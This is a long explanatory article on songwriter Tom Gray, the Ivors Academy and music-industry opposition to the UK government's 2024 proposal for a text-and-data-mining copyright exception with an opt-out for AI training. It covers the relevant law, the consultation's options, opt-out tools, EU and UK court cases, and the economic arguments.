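# Tom Gray's opposition to the UK's proposed copyright exception for AI training

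## Tom Gray and the government's proposal

On 17 December 2024 the UK government proposed changing copyright law to let AI companies train commercial models on songs, books, pictures and other protected work without permission, unless the owner had opted out. Songwriters' organisations opposed the plan, including the Ivors Academy, whose chair is Tom Gray of the rock band Gomez. Gray had stood for Parliament five months before the proposal as a candidate for Labour, the party of the ministers promoting it.

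Gray, born in Southport in 1977, co-founded Gomez and is one of its three singers. The band won the Mercury Prize in 1998 with *Bring It On*, and he has since composed for film, theatre and television. He began campaigning in March 2020, when he started Broken Record, which called for artists and songwriters to get a larger share of streaming royalties. Later that year, The Courier reported, he gave evidence to the House of Commons culture committee's inquiry into streaming. His campaign had helped bring about that inquiry. Artists still receive a smaller share of streaming income than record companies or streaming services. Prospect's *How can songwriters survive in the age of AI?* (2025) puts the artists' share at 16 per cent, the record companies' at 41 and the streaming services' at 29.

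Gray's first opponents were inside the music business, and some of them were powerful. When the Ivors Academy's board made him chair at the start of February 2022, he said he expected "some uneasiness" about it. Some online biographies wrongly date the appointment to February 2021, but Complete Music Update's *Tom Gray becomes Chair of the Ivors Academy* (2022) appeared on 1 February 2022, days after Gray's predecessor, Crispin Hunt, announced that he was standing down.

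The Academy, founded in 1944, is the UK's professional association for songwriters and composers and presents the Ivor Novello Awards. Its members elect a senate, which elects a board, which elects the chair, as Gray explained in a statement printed in Music Week's *Tom Gray elected as chair of the Ivors Academy*. He won re-election by the same process in January 2025, while the government was still taking responses to its proposal. He was still chair that November, when he gave a welcome speech at the Ivors Classical Awards, which Thoroughly Good covered in *Ivors Classical Awards 2025* (2025).

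According to New York Music Month's short biography *Tom Gray*, he is also an elected member of PRS for Music's council and sits on the board of UK Music, an umbrella body for the industry. PRS is a collecting society, which licenses rights on behalf of many members and shares out the money. If AI companies had to buy licences for music, such societies would be obvious sellers, so Gray has an institutional interest in the question as well as a songwriter's.

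In December 2023 Gray beat the comedian Eddie Izzard to become Labour's candidate for Brighton Pavilion. At the general election of July 2024 he lost to Siân Berry of the Green Party, with 27.7 per cent of the vote to her 55, but Labour won nationally. In the new Labour government, Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, and Lisa Nandy, the culture secretary, took charge of the copyright plan.

Few comments by Gray on AI are on record. The main ones appear in Music Week's *'We need real change'*, which announced his re-election. He said songwriting and composing were "under sincere threat" and that, with AI arriving, "our industry hasn't got its own house in order". He promised to keep pressing both government and industry to see how deep the crisis went. His complaint was about record companies and publishers at least as much as ministers, and he did not mention copyright exceptions or opt-outs.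 No statement by Gray on the opt-out, and none addressed to Kyle, has come to light.

Organisations made the detailed objections. According to *Sound check the future of music*, by the law firm Bird & Bird, the Ivors Academy and the Musicians' Union argued that the proposals risked letting developers train on creators' work without permission, transparency or fair payment. Both belong to the Council of Music Makers (CMM), which also includes the Featured Artists Coalition, the Music Managers Forum and the Music Producers Guild. On the day the government published its plan, the CMM said in a joint statement that "explicit consent must always be secured from music-makers", whether by technology companies or by rights holders. Music Week carried the statement in *Music industry voices concerns as UK government launches consultation on copyright*.

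That last phrase is aimed at the CMM's own allies. A music-maker is a songwriter, composer, performer or producer. A rights holder is whoever owns or controls the copyright, which in music is often a publisher or a label. The whole industry agreed that AI companies should ask permission first, but not on whom they should ask, and in particular whether a label that owns a recording may license it for AI training without asking the people who made it.

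### What the law already said

Training an AI model involves copying works before the model starts learning from them. In the simplified account given by the UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a developer gathers a very large dataset, often billions of items and much of it from the open web, then removes duplicates and poor material and converts the rest into numbers that software can handle. For text, the model then repeatedly predicts missing words and so learns the patterns of the language.

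Section 16 of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 reserves certain acts, including copying, to the copyright owner. Anyone else needs permission, usually a licence, unless a copyright exception allows a particular use without the owner's consent. The Act has exceptions for purposes including quotation, news reporting and teaching. It protects only the expression in a work and leaves facts and ideas free for anyone to use, which is why much of the legal argument over training concerns the copies rather than what the model has learned from them.

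The closest exception for AI is section 29A, which covers text and data mining (TDM). TDM means copying large amounts of material so that software can analyse it, and the government also uses the term for AI training. The researcher must already have lawful access to the work, for example through a subscription. The research must be non-commercial, so the exception does not cover a company training a model for sale. Individual researchers and institutions can both rely on section 29A, but it does not extend to the separate right that protects databases.

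Some developers point instead to section 28A, which permits temporary copies made during a technological process, such as those in a browser's cache. The government said it was unclear whether this covers the training of generative models. Developers also argue that they did the copying outside the UK. Copyright is territorial, so the law of the country where the copying takes place applies, and a model trained in California does not come under section 16 merely because people in Leeds use it.

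The UK government's consultation paper, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2024), states that copying works to train a model requires a licence unless an exception applies. It also states that the application of the law to training is disputed, and gives this uncertainty as a main reason for changing the law. Many in the music industry replied that the law was already clear.

### The plan that failed first

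This was the second attempt in three years. The previous, Conservative government consulted on the subject in 2021 and announced in 2022 that it would widen the research exception to cover TDM for any purpose, including commercial training. Rights holders would have had no way to opt out, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya noted in *UK Government consultation on copyright and AI* (2024).

The plan had little support outside government. Only 13 of the 88 responses to the consultation favoured it, according to Brunel University's *Inside the music industry's battle with the UK government*, though the sample was small and people who dislike a proposal are the most likely to respond. A House of Lords committee called the plan "misguided" and said it should be scrapped. Ministers backed away from it in February 2023. *UK government launches consultation on AI and copyright*, by the law firm Reed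 Smith, attributes the retreat to intense lobbying by the creative industries.

Ministers then tried to get the two sides to agree on a voluntary code of practice, but those talks also broke down, according to Pinsent Masons, another law firm. When Labour took office in July 2024, the law had not changed since 2021, although generative AI had become a mass-market product.

### Four options, one of them preferred

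The new consultation ran from 17 December 2024 to 25 February 2025. Ministers had three objectives: rights holders should control the use of their work and be able to charge for it, AI developers should have easy and lawful access to large volumes of material, and everyone should know more about what the models were trained on. They offered four options, numbered 0 to 3.

Option 0 was to leave the law unchanged. The government thought this would prolong the uncertainty for everyone and harm small firms and new entrants most.

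Under Option 1, developers would need an express licence for every copyright work they trained on. The rule would also apply to firms that trained abroad but offered their services in the UK. This would have met the first objective more directly than any other option in the paper. The government objected that developers would go to the EU and the US, where the rules were looser, that some of the most capable models might never reach British users, and that musicians might end up with no more licensing income than before.

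Option 2 was a broad exception for any purpose with few or no restrictions, similar to Singapore's. It was essentially the 2022 plan, but ministers now argued against it. They said rights holders would lose both control and payment, and that such a wide exception might be hard to reconcile with the UK's treaty obligations. Those treaties allow exceptions only in certain special cases that do not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work or unreasonably prejudice the owner's legitimate interests.

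That left Option 3, a text and data mining exception with an opt-out. The government made its preference for this option clear by calling it the main object of the consultation and using the paper's first question to ask whether respondents agreed that it would best meet the objectives.

### What Option 3 required

The exception in Option 3 would have covered TDM for any purpose, commercial training included, on a number of conditions.

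The developer had to have lawful access to the work. This condition is easy to meet for anything posted openly on the internet. For material behind a paywall, the developer has to pay for a subscription, and the government suggested that rights holders could include a charge for mining in the subscription price.

The exception would apply only if the rights holder had not opted out. Opting out is legally called rights reservation, and a developer who copied a reserved work without a licence would infringe copyright. For works online, the reservation would have to be machine-readable, in a format as standardised as possible. The tune, words, recording and performances in one song can all have different owners, and the government proposed that a reservation for any one of these rights holders should be enough to keep the whole work out of the exception. However, a publisher or label would often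 make the reservation, because it had gained control of the rights by contract.

Developers would also have to disclose what they had trained on and how they had obtained it. The government had not decided how far these transparency duties should go. It suggested that developers might have to name particular works and datasets, say who runs a web crawler (software that collects pages automatically) and for what purpose, keep records, and prove that they had respected opt-outs. It also raised concerns about the burden on small companies and about trade secrets, which left room for much weaker requirements.

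According to the consultation paper, current law requires a company to get permission before copying a songwriter's demo from her website in the UK to train a commercial model. Under Option 3, the company could copy the demo unless she acted to prevent it. Nandy presented the package as a way for musicians to "know and control how their content is used by AI firms". Complete Music Update's *UK government proposes copyright exception* (2024), however, said the exception would technically leave creators with less control, in exchange for more clarity and transparency. That is legally correct, but the government based its case on what happened in practice, where musicians could seldom find out that a developer had used their work.

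The government's proposal was modelled on EU law. Article 4 of the EU's 2019 directive on copyright in the digital single market requires member states to allow copying of lawfully accessible works for text and data mining (TDM). Under Article 4(3), the exception doesn't apply if the rights holder has expressly reserved the rights "in an appropriate manner", such as by machine-readable means for content online. At the time, only the EU had combined a TDM exception with an opt-out, according to the law firm Simmons & Simmons in *How can AI and copyright co-exist?*. A separate EU law, the AI Act, requires developers to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. Option 3 would have put the exception, with its opt-out, and a transparency rule into one package.

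The UK government acknowledged problems with its model in its own paper. It said that EU practice on machine-readable opt-outs was inconsistent, that it was not always clear what counted as a valid opt-out, and that nobody knew how far the opt-out system had led to more licensing.

Perhaps for that reason, the government said opt-out standards and transparency measures had to be effective, accessible and widely adopted, and promised that "we would not introduce an exception without them". This was a real concession compared with 2022, but it was a statement of policy, not a clause in a bill. The paper also set no test for when a standard would count as effective and did not specify who would judge it. The government said the tools that existed in December 2024 had "significant technical limitations" and that too few people used them.

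## Why Gray's side says musicians could not use an opt-out

Ministers had admitted that the existing tools were weak, and this became the main practical argument against Option 3. Organisations around Gray made that argument, but as far as any record shows, Gray himself did not. The "sincere threat" remark, which Prospect quoted in June 2025, comes from the announcement of his re-election. The rest of that announcement, Record of the Day's *Tom Gray re-elected as Chair of The Ivors Academy*, is mostly about money. Gray said the British public had invested in music for generations, through the BBC, education and arts funding, and that global corporations took most of the return.

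He returned to pay in his speech at the Ivor Novello Awards in May 2025, which Music Week covered in *Ivors Academy chair Tom Gray marks 70 years of the songwriting ceremony*. He listed fair pay and contract transparency among the Academy's causes. He also mocked streaming recommendations, joking about a songwriter whose success depends on whether an algorithm matches the depths of her soul to somebody's spin session. He did not mention opt-outs on either occasion.

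The nearest thing to a position Gray shares is in *Five fundamentals for music and AI* by the Council of Music Makers (CMM), which the Ivors Academy supports as a member of the alliance. The CMM wanted no new copyright exceptions and said that neither rights holders nor technology companies could infer a music-maker's consent. The Council of Music Makers (2024) stood by those demands in its response to the government's plan.

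An opt-out treats silence as consent, so even one that worked perfectly would fail the CMM's test. UK Music, on whose board Gray sits, made the same objection in its response to the consultation, saying that consent "must be obtained, never assumed". This is an objection of principle, but evidence can settle the separate claim that musicians could not use an opt-out even if they wanted to.

### Who holds the opt-out

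Several people may own rights in one song. A cover version adds a separate set of rights in the new recording, which the owner of the first recording does not control.

The UK government acknowledged in its March 2026 report that the person who made a work does not always have the authority to license it. A songwriter who has assigned her copyright to a publisher cannot opt out herself. She can ask the publisher to reserve the rights, but the publisher can refuse unless her contract says otherwise.

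The government suggested that one owner's reservation should protect the whole work. That would help a musician who wanted to opt out if any one of the owners agreed with her. Some respondents to the consultation warned that the status of the opt-out might be unclear if one collaborator opted out and the others did not.

### Notices on websites, in files and in registers

The most common form of opt-out is a text file called robots.txt. A website's owner puts it at the root of the domain and lists in it which crawlers may visit and which pages they should avoid. Crawlers are supposed to read the file before collecting anything, but compliance is voluntary.

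A songwriter can use a robots.txt file to tell AI crawlers to stay away from her own website, but not from her work on a streaming service, video platform or lyric site, because a crawler checks the file of the site it is visiting. Several popular hosting platforms let users block the common AI crawlers by ticking a box, but users have to know the option exists, and somebody has to keep the list of crawlers up to date. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards, has been working on a version that would let owners refuse whole categories of use, such as training, while still admitting search engines. By March 2026 its working group had not agreed how to treat AI systems that fetch a page to answer a user's question.

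The News Media Association, which represents publishers, says some crawlers also ignore the file or get round it. It told the government that some AI developers were impersonating reputable bots and human readers and switching between internet addresses to avoid blocks. Since July 2025, Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites, has blocked AI crawlers by default on the sites it hosts. Crawlers cannot simply disregard this block, because it operates on the network. But it covers only the copies of a song on those sites, and a song is usually on a great many sites.

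Alternatively, a label can attach the notice to the song by writing a reservation into the music file's metadata, the descriptive information stored with the recording, but the notice often gets lost. Music organisations told the government that third parties may remove a recording's metadata each time they copy it, for example when they dub it onto a video for a user-upload platform. The Association of Photographers made the same complaint about pictures, saying such data "cannot be locked". UK law already prohibits removing rights information and provides for criminal penalties, but a songwriter would first have to find out who had removed it.

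Less work is under way on this in music than one might expect. DDEX, which sets data standards for the music business, has been investigating metadata for songs that AI helped to make. This metadata would help listeners who want to know what they are hearing, but it would not give crawlers an instruction to avoid a human songwriter's work.

Fingerprinting software recognises a recording from its sound, so it works even if the recording's label has been stripped out. The BPI, the trade body for record companies, said the developers of one model, Stable Audio Open, had used this kind of software to remove copyright music from a dataset before training. This is probably the most promising tool for musicians, because the developer does the work. But the software can only recognise recordings in its reference database, and a fingerprint of one recording does not by itself identify a new recording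 of the same song.

A fingerprint also does not show whether the owner has reserved their rights, so developers would need a register where owners record this. The government noted that a register can cover works already in a dataset, whatever their metadata. But it requires more infrastructure than the other methods, and every developer has to consult it.

None of these methods removes a song from a model that has already trained on it. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers in response to a huge number of works at once, and the model has no separate file for each song that an engineer could delete. The law academics' association BILETA told the government that opting out later was not technically feasible. OpenAI worried that checking for newly reserved works before each training run would create a cycle of "verification, removal, and retraining", and developers generally wanted a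 reservation to count only when they acquired the data. Under that rule, an opt-out would not affect copies they had already collected, which could include most of an established songwriter's catalogue.

A musician would also have trouble telling whether an opt-out had worked. If an AI company releases a song that sounds like hers, the company may have ignored her notice, found a copy without one, trained on her work before she posted the notice, or never used her work. She can't tell which without knowing what was in the training data, which is why the creative industries consider the transparency duties so important.

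### One song, 31 copies

In an invented example, four people write a song and assign their rights to three publishers, with two of the writers sharing one. A label owns the recording. Copies of the song or its lyrics are in 31 places on 11 websites: the band's site, the label's site, three streaming services, five lyric sites, and a video platform with one official video and 20 fan videos.

Leaving aside performers' rights, four companies could reserve rights in this song, but none of its four writers could. The table shows how much each kind of notice would cover if the companies used it.

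| Notice | Who has to act | Copies covered | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| robots.txt on their own sites | The band and the label | 2 | 29 copies on nine other sites |
| Metadata in the official audio and video files | The label, and every platform that handles the files | 6 at most | 20 fan videos and five pages of lyrics |
| A register, with software to match sound and text | One publisher or the label, and every AI developer | Up to 31 | Anything the software fails to match |

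The streaming services and the video platform could block AI crawlers from another 24 copies, leaving only the lyric pages exposed. That would protect this song better than anything its writers could do, but the decision would be up to the platforms.

The table counts copies that carry or trigger a notice, but the law may protect a different set. Rights holders wanted a reservation made in one place to cover the work everywhere. Under that rule, one publisher's valid notice would make it unlawful to train on any of the 31 copies without a licence. AI developers preferred signals that apply only to the location where they are placed, which would let them train on every unmarked copy. The choice between these rules matters more than the quality of any tool, and respondents to the consultation mostly disagreed about it.

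Option 3 applied only to material the developer could lawfully access, which rights holders argued plainly excluded pirated copies. Some of the 20 fan videos might therefore fall outside the exception even without an opt-out. But a crawler can't easily tell which uploads are licensed, and neither can a songwriter trying to work out whether she needs to do anything.

### Letting the societies do it

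Supporters of an opt-out reasonably replied to much of this that individual musicians need not do the work. Open Future (2025), a European think tank that campaigns for open access to knowledge, told the government that the exception should apply unless the rights holder had expressly reserved the work in a machine-readable way. A developer collecting billions of items cannot read each owner's terms or write to each owner, but software can check every item for a standard signal. Open Future also wanted to widen the exception by making the test whether a work was lawfully accessible, rather than whether the particular user had lawful access to it.

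Google and Meta argued that robots.txt was already a good enough signal. Google said site owners overwhelmingly reported that they understood the file and could use it properly. Google may well be right about site owners. Cloudflare's figures for 2025, which the government cited, showed that robots.txt files completely blocked AI crawlers more often than any other crawlers, so plenty of people had learned to use it. But Google's evidence does not cover songwriters whose work is on somebody else's site.

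She thinks collective action is the better answer. IMRO, the Irish collecting society for songwriters and publishers, has already used its *AI Text & Data Mining Reservation* to reserve the mining rights in all the musical works it administers, along with their lyrics. IMRO states there that training on them without a licence is an infringement. Its members need not fill in a form for each song. With its members' authority, a British society such as PRS could do the same and reserve the songs of the four writers in the example in an afternoon.

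This weakens UK Music's claim, in a statement carried in Classical Music's *Music industry voices call for AI rethink*, that creators would have to opt out of "each and every AI company's individual policy". The claim fairly describes the voluntary schemes that some AI firms run, but it is a poor description of Option 3, under which the government wanted standardised reservations that any developer's software could read. UK Music could fairly say that no such standard was ready, but it was describing what would happen if the plan failed, rather than what the government proposed.

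Collective action also has problems. IMRO's notice is a page of prose on its own website. A crawler that collects lyrics from another site would not normally visit that page, and if it did, its operator would still need to work out which lyrics belong to IMRO's members. A society that handles songs can't reserve the rights in recordings, so the labels would have to act as well.

Musicians have reason to be wary of relying on labels and publishers. In June 2026, 29 organisations representing artists, songwriters and managers complained that major music companies were making AI deals without properly consulting the people whose work they were licensing. The Line of Best Fit's *Global coalition demands consent in music industry AI agreements* (2026) reports that some artists and songwriters had received letters saying their work was already included in such agreements. A label might opt its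 whole catalogue out of training by every AI company and then license it to one of them, in which case the work of a singer who objected to AI training would still be in the dataset, even though the opt-out had worked as designed.

### What happened in the EU

The EU adopted its exception in 2019, so Europe should offer the best evidence of whether an opt-out can work. In the most informative court case so far, the German photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a non-profit that compiles datasets for AI training, for copying one of his photographs from a stock-photo agency's website. The agency's terms of use prohibited automated copying, but the prohibition was written in ordinary English.

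Kneschke lost in the Hamburg regional court in 2024 and lost his appeal in December 2025. The regional court suggested, without having to decide the point, that software might now be able to understand a reservation written in plain language. The appeal court held that the agency's wording had not been machine-readable when LAION made its copy in 2021. The UK government interpreted the rulings to mean that the EU exception covers the copying done to assemble a dataset, provided that the works are lawfully accessible and nobody has reserved the rights in them.

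The case shows that an owner can object in words any human reader would understand and still fail to opt out. It also suggests that prose notices like IMRO's may fail, at least for copies that developers made some years ago. But the rulings come from one country's courts and concern one picture. The EU's Court of Justice has yet to answer questions a national court referred to it about the exception. Language software has also improved so much since 2021 that a court might decide differently about a copy made today.

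British researchers who examined the opt-out mostly found problems with it. CREATe, a copyright research centre at the University of Glasgow with less at stake than either industry, told the government in *Copyright and AI* (2025) that reserving rights was technically difficult and would increase costs, and that permission should remain the default. Lees and Pavis (2025), in *Response to the Intellectual Property Office consultation on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, reported finding no proven opt-out system anywhere. BILETA pointed out that one work could carry conflicting notices on different websites. The British Copyright Council, which speaks for rights holders, called the wording of the EU opt-out ambiguous and complex.

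Music authors in continental Europe objected mainly to the timing. In a statement on The Trichordist, a blog that campaigns for artists' rights, they said AI companies had scraped the whole history of recorded music before authors had a fair chance to opt out, or even knew how. The statement gave no figures, and the claim is hard to check because developers have disclosed so little about their training data. The order of events partly supports them, since the EU passed its exception before it looked for tools to make opting out work. By March 2026 the European Commission had commissioned a study of whether a central opt-out register was feasible, and had only recently begun consulting on which technical opt-out protocols to recognise.

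Things were improving by then. Developers who sign the EU's code of practice for AI commit to obeying robots.txt and identifying rights reservations in metadata. The UK government expected British rights holders to get some of the benefit, because developers tend to use the same systems in every country. The European record suggests that a country that legislates before the tools exist may wait many years for them, but it does not prove that an opt-out can never work.

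British ministers had promised that working opt-out tools would come before Option 3. In a House of Lords debate on 30 January 2025, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Creative Industries* (2025), one peer recalled that promise and asked the minister to repeat it. Under the promise, the state of the tools in 2025 was a reason to delay Option 3. Opponents who wanted it dropped had to show that the tools would stay bad, and few tried. At a roundtable of 25 people from the creative industries held by Creative PEC (2025), a research centre, some participants said practical and technical difficulties might prevent an effective opt-out, which is a more cautious claim than "unworkable".

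Ed Newton-Rex wrote in *Generative AI opt-outs are unfair and unworkable* that opt-outs "simply do not work" and give rights holders only an "illusion of control". He runs Fairly Trained, a non-profit that promotes ethical generative AI, and was previously head of audio at the AI company Stability AI. A year later, the government reached a milder but similar conclusion in its March 2026 report. It found that tools were developing rapidly but did not yet meet all rights holders' needs, and that both adoption and compliance were a problem.

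No one knows how many musicians would have opted out. Several large AI developers opposed Option 3 because they expected so many owners to opt out that the exception would be nearly useless to them. Creators' groups also opposed it, but because they thought few owners would manage to opt out, leaving developers free to use most work. The government said it could not forecast which would happen.

An opt-out may have been workable for large rights holders but not for individual musicians. The government thought the owners of high-value works were more likely to opt out, and that individuals and small firms would find it hardest because they have less time, money and technical knowledge. A major label has lawyers and engineers who can opt its catalogue out. The Creators' Rights Alliance, which represents individual creators' organisations, said the job would be "impossible" for one person with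 a large body of work. If so, AI companies would still need licences for the most valuable catalogues, and the music they could use for free would come mainly from the people least able to opt out.

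## Gray and the ministers on whether the law needed changing

Although the poor state of the opt-out tools was a reason to wait, ministers argued that the existing law was failing musicians as well as AI companies. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said at the launch that the law "does not support either our creative industries or our AI sectors", in a statement Music Week published in full. He called the plan "a balanced package", and later refused to be forced to choose a side.

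Lisa Nandy, the culture secretary, talked about payment as well as control, saying she wanted creative people to "be able to seek licensing deals and fair payment". The government said major music and news companies had already signed such deals, but many other rights holders had not managed to. That was a fair point, since a record company can get a meeting with an AI developer much more easily than a songwriter.

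In the UK government's statement to the House of Commons on 18 December 2024, Chris Bryant, the creative industries minister, made the fullest case for changing the law. He argued that AI developers were training abroad on British work they had copied there, and that British creators got neither control nor payment. If nothing changed, he said, "in two or three years' time all UK content will have been scraped" by a company in another country. He wanted to "bring all that home", so that developers would train in Britain, with legal security, on work they had licensed and paid for. He also repeated the government's objection that Option 1, which would require explicit permission, might keep AI models out of Britain without stopping developers from training on British work overseas.

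Bryant thought there was "a potential win-win solution" if the exception, the opt-out and the transparency duties were introduced together. He had spent part of the previous weekend trying to opt out while posing as various musicians, and had found it "phenomenally difficult and complicated". When the Liberal Democrat spokesperson asked for examples of successful opt-outs, Bryant said there were none. He denied that the government had taken the AI companies' side, and said that with a good enough system an opt-out "might look remarkably like opt in".

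The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, also argued for reform in *Rebooting Copyright*. It said current law gave "insufficient clarity" to creators and developers, which impeded innovation without addressing creators' concerns about consent and compensation. If that is right, leaving the law unchanged does not protect songwriters.

### Gray's missing reply

Kyle was the MP for Hove and Portslade, next to Brighton Pavilion, where Gray had stood for the same party five months earlier. There is no known reply from Gray to Kyle, Bryant or Nandy. The closest is his promise in Music Week, on his re-election in January 2025, to keep pressing the government. In his Ivor Novello Awards speech on 22 May 2025, he told songwriters that contracts evolve "because enough people make enough polite noise", but Music Week's account has no mention of ministers or legislation.

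The Ivors Academy answered the government through the Council of Music Makers (CMM). The CMM welcomed the consultation as "a unique moment" to protect individual creators and build "a dynamic licensing market", which is close to what Nandy said she wanted. But it thought the existing "gold-standard, robust copyright framework" could deliver that market, provided music-makers gave their consent and got a fair share of the money.

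UK Music, on whose board Gray sits, used much harsher language. In UK Music's *The Prime Minister holds the dreams of our industry in his hands*, chief executive Tom Kiehl accused the government of being ready to make the music industry "a sacrificial lamb" to please American technology companies. Gray may or may not have put it that way himself.

### Was the law uncertain?

Kyle said the package would "address uncertainty about how copyright law applies to AI". The UK government said in the consultation's foreword that this uncertainty was undermining investment. Later in the paper, it said that because of a "lack of clarity", leading developers were training their models in countries with "clearer or more permissive rules".

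Making the law clearer is different from making it more permissive. If developers leave because they can't tell what British law requires, a court ruling or a short clarifying act would help, even if it firmly favoured the musicians. But if they leave because American law may let them train without paying, clarifying British law in the musicians' favour would only reinforce their decision. An exception would address both problems, but only the complaint about clarity made it sound like a neutral clarification of the law.

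Rights holders denied that the law needed clarifying. The British Copyright Council wrote in *UK government launches copyright artificial intelligence consultation* that it did "not recognise claims" of a lack of legal clarity. On 30 May 2025 an open letter, openletter.earth's *UK government correction of misleading claims on AI & copyright* (2025), asked Kyle to correct the record. Its signatories wrote that "there is no uncertainty", and that a company breaks UK law if it trains a commercial generative model on protected work without a licence. They said that Kyle and other ministers had since accepted that the law was clear, but had never admitted misleading the people who read the consultation. The letter gathered 677 signatures, the first from Ed Newton-Rex, the critic of opt-outs. The site displays about 40 of the names, and Gray's is not among them.

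Academics without a catalogue to protect were less sure. BILETA, the law academics' association, told the government there was a "lack of evidence at present" that training generative models leads to copyright infringement, but it also criticised the opt-out. RAi UK (2025), a research programme on responsible AI, agreed with ministers that the law lacked clarity. But it thought substantial commercial use was unlikely to fall under the existing exceptions, and its researchers also disliked a broad opt-out.

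The only British case that might have settled the matter left it unresolved. Getty Images, which owns a large library of photographs and film, sued Stability AI, the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion, originally claiming that Stability had infringed its copyright by copying its pictures to train the model. To win that claim, Getty had to show that the copying took place in the UK. According to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*, by the trial Getty accepted that it had no evidence of this and abandoned the claim, along with another about the images the model produced.

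That left a claim for secondary infringement, which covers dealing in infringing copies that somebody else may have made. The 1988 Act forbids importing or distributing an "article" while knowing, or having reason to believe, that it is an infringing copy. An article made abroad can count as an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. The rule clearly covers pirated CDs, and Getty argued that it also covered an AI model.

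Mrs Justice Joanna Smith ruled on Getty's claims on 4 November 2025. As Wilkins (2025) explains in *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others*, she accepted that an article can be intangible, so a downloaded model is not exempt merely because it has no physical form. But she held that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy because it had learned from the pictures without storing them. The copyright claim therefore failed, and Getty won only a limited finding on trade marks.

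In December the judge gave Getty permission to appeal on secondary infringement. She also had wording added to the order to make clear that the court had not ruled on the abandoned copyright claim, as Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings* reports. The appeal came before the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*, and no judgment has come to light. Even a complete victory for Getty would concern models imported from abroad and would not directly decide whether a company may copy songs on a server in Britain to train a model.

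The High Court's ruling is still bad news for songwriters. A company might copy a songwriter's work in California, train a model on it there and sell access to the model in Leeds. If the model does not store her songs, supplying it in the UK does not by itself make the company liable for secondary infringement. That supports Bryant's complaint that British law could not reach the training that mattered. But Option 3 would not have reached it either, because it included no new copyright requirements for models trained abroad. Only Option 1 did, and ministers argued against that option, which would have required licences in all cases.

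By March 2026 the government had moved much closer to its critics' position. It said in its impact assessment that developers would usually need permission to copy protected works for training in the UK, with exceptions only in "limited and fact-specific circumstances". It now listed the scope of those exceptions and the status of models trained abroad as the disputed points. The open letter was therefore mostly right about ordinary commercial training in Britain, but its claim of "no uncertainty" was too strong, because no British court has decided the question.

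### Would an exception bring AI investment to Britain?

None of the large figures in the impact assessment measures the effect of an exception. The assessment put the AI sector's contribution to the economy at about £12 billion in 2024 and said this could reach between £20 billion and £90 billion in 2030. That range is roughly what £12 billion would become if it grew by 10 to 40 per cent a year for six years, regardless of what happens to copyright. Another estimate, of £55 billion to £140 billion in 2030, covers AI adoption across the whole economy, which can include British firms using models trained abroad. The government put no monetary value on the costs or benefits of any of the four options and no longer named a preferred one.

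Some evidence suggests that copyright keeps developers away. The government knew of no frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose systems) trained in a British data centre. UK-based companies developed around 11 per cent of the world's "notable models" in 2010–14, around 3 per cent in 2020–24 and none in 2025. The government thought copyright was probably a barrier to training frontier models, but it also pointed to energy costs and the availability of computing power.

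Other figures suggest that copyright is a fairly small obstacle to AI in Britain. The AI sector more than doubled its output between 2023 and 2024 under existing copyright law. About one in three British AI start-ups was reportedly considering relocating, but they mostly cited funding and access to a larger market, and only a little over 10 per cent mentioned regulation of any kind. Among businesses in general, about 1 per cent said that copyright-related legal risk was stopping or delaying their use of AI.

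Even if copyright were the main obstacle, Option 3 might not have removed it. Ministers justified this compromise by its economic benefit, but the government expected it to make Britain less competitive than Option 2, the broad exception with no opt-out, though more attractive than it is today. The government also accepted that the cost of licensing reserved works, together with the transparency duties, might still leave the UK with no frontier training at all. During the consultation, a start-up witness told a UK Parliament committee that Option 2 was the one to choose "if we want to compete with the likes of the United States".

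The ministers' case was stronger for smaller firms. A British company that adapts another developer's model for, say, medical records may be unable to move its training overseas, as a large developer can, so legal permission to copy more material could make a real difference to it. But the government said it was also uncertain whether Option 3 would help these firms, and was still gathering evidence.

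American research cited in the assessment found that technology and hardware firms spent 5.25 per cent more on research and development in countries with fair use, the flexible copyright exception in US law. Those countries differ from Britain in many other ways, so the finding only weakly supports any particular reform. Researchers at ai@cam, the University of Cambridge's AI programme, argued that unregulated use of generative AI would not necessarily produce growth.

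The creative side also used a flattering number. Bryant told the Commons that the creative industries were worth £125 billion, and the CMM put the figure at over £100 billion. By 2024 the total had reached £146 billion, compared with £12 billion for the AI sector, but £62 billion of it came from software and computer services, a category that includes AI developers. Without that category, the creative industries come to about £84 billion, which is still far more than AI but includes advertising, film and publishing as well as music.

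### More licences, or fewer?

Nandy and Bryant said the plan would lead to more licensing because rights holders would reserve their works, transparency duties would reveal who was using them, and developers would have to pay for reserved material. But Jo Twist, chief executive of the BPI, the record companies' trade body, told Music Week that an exception would "further disincentivise tech companies" from agreeing licences and would amount to a multibillion-pound subsidy to overseas corporations. The British Copyright Council said the exception would in effect give free access. Bird & Bird describe a related objection, that the exception would arrive just as a commercial market was starting to form.

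On the law alone, the critics have the stronger argument, because an exception can't by itself give anyone more reason to buy a licence. Option 3 would have given owners no new right to refuse. If every owner had opted out, the legal position would have been about the same as it is now, and if some had not, developers could have used those owners' works without paying.

Free songs could also lower the price of reserved ones. A developer that needs a few thousand folk ballads can use almost any, so it will take the free ones first. The UK government acknowledged in its assessment that demand for reserved works might fall where unreserved ones could replace them. A famous catalogue with no close substitute would be less affected.

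Any increase in licensing would have to come from the rest of the package. Transparency duties would help a songwriter find out who had copied her work. The government cited a survey by an artists' collecting society in which 22 per cent of respondents said AI developers had used their work and 63 per cent were unsure. Common technical standards would make it cheaper to identify an owner and agree terms. But Parliament could introduce both without an exception, and Option 1 included the transparency duties.

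Bryant would presumably answer that a right to refuse is worth little if the copying happens in California. An exception might persuade developers to train in Britain, where they would have to pay for works whose owners had reserved their rights. The argument is coherent, but it depends on developers coming, and the government could not say that they would. If they stayed abroad, the government expected Option 3 to have little effect on licensing either way.

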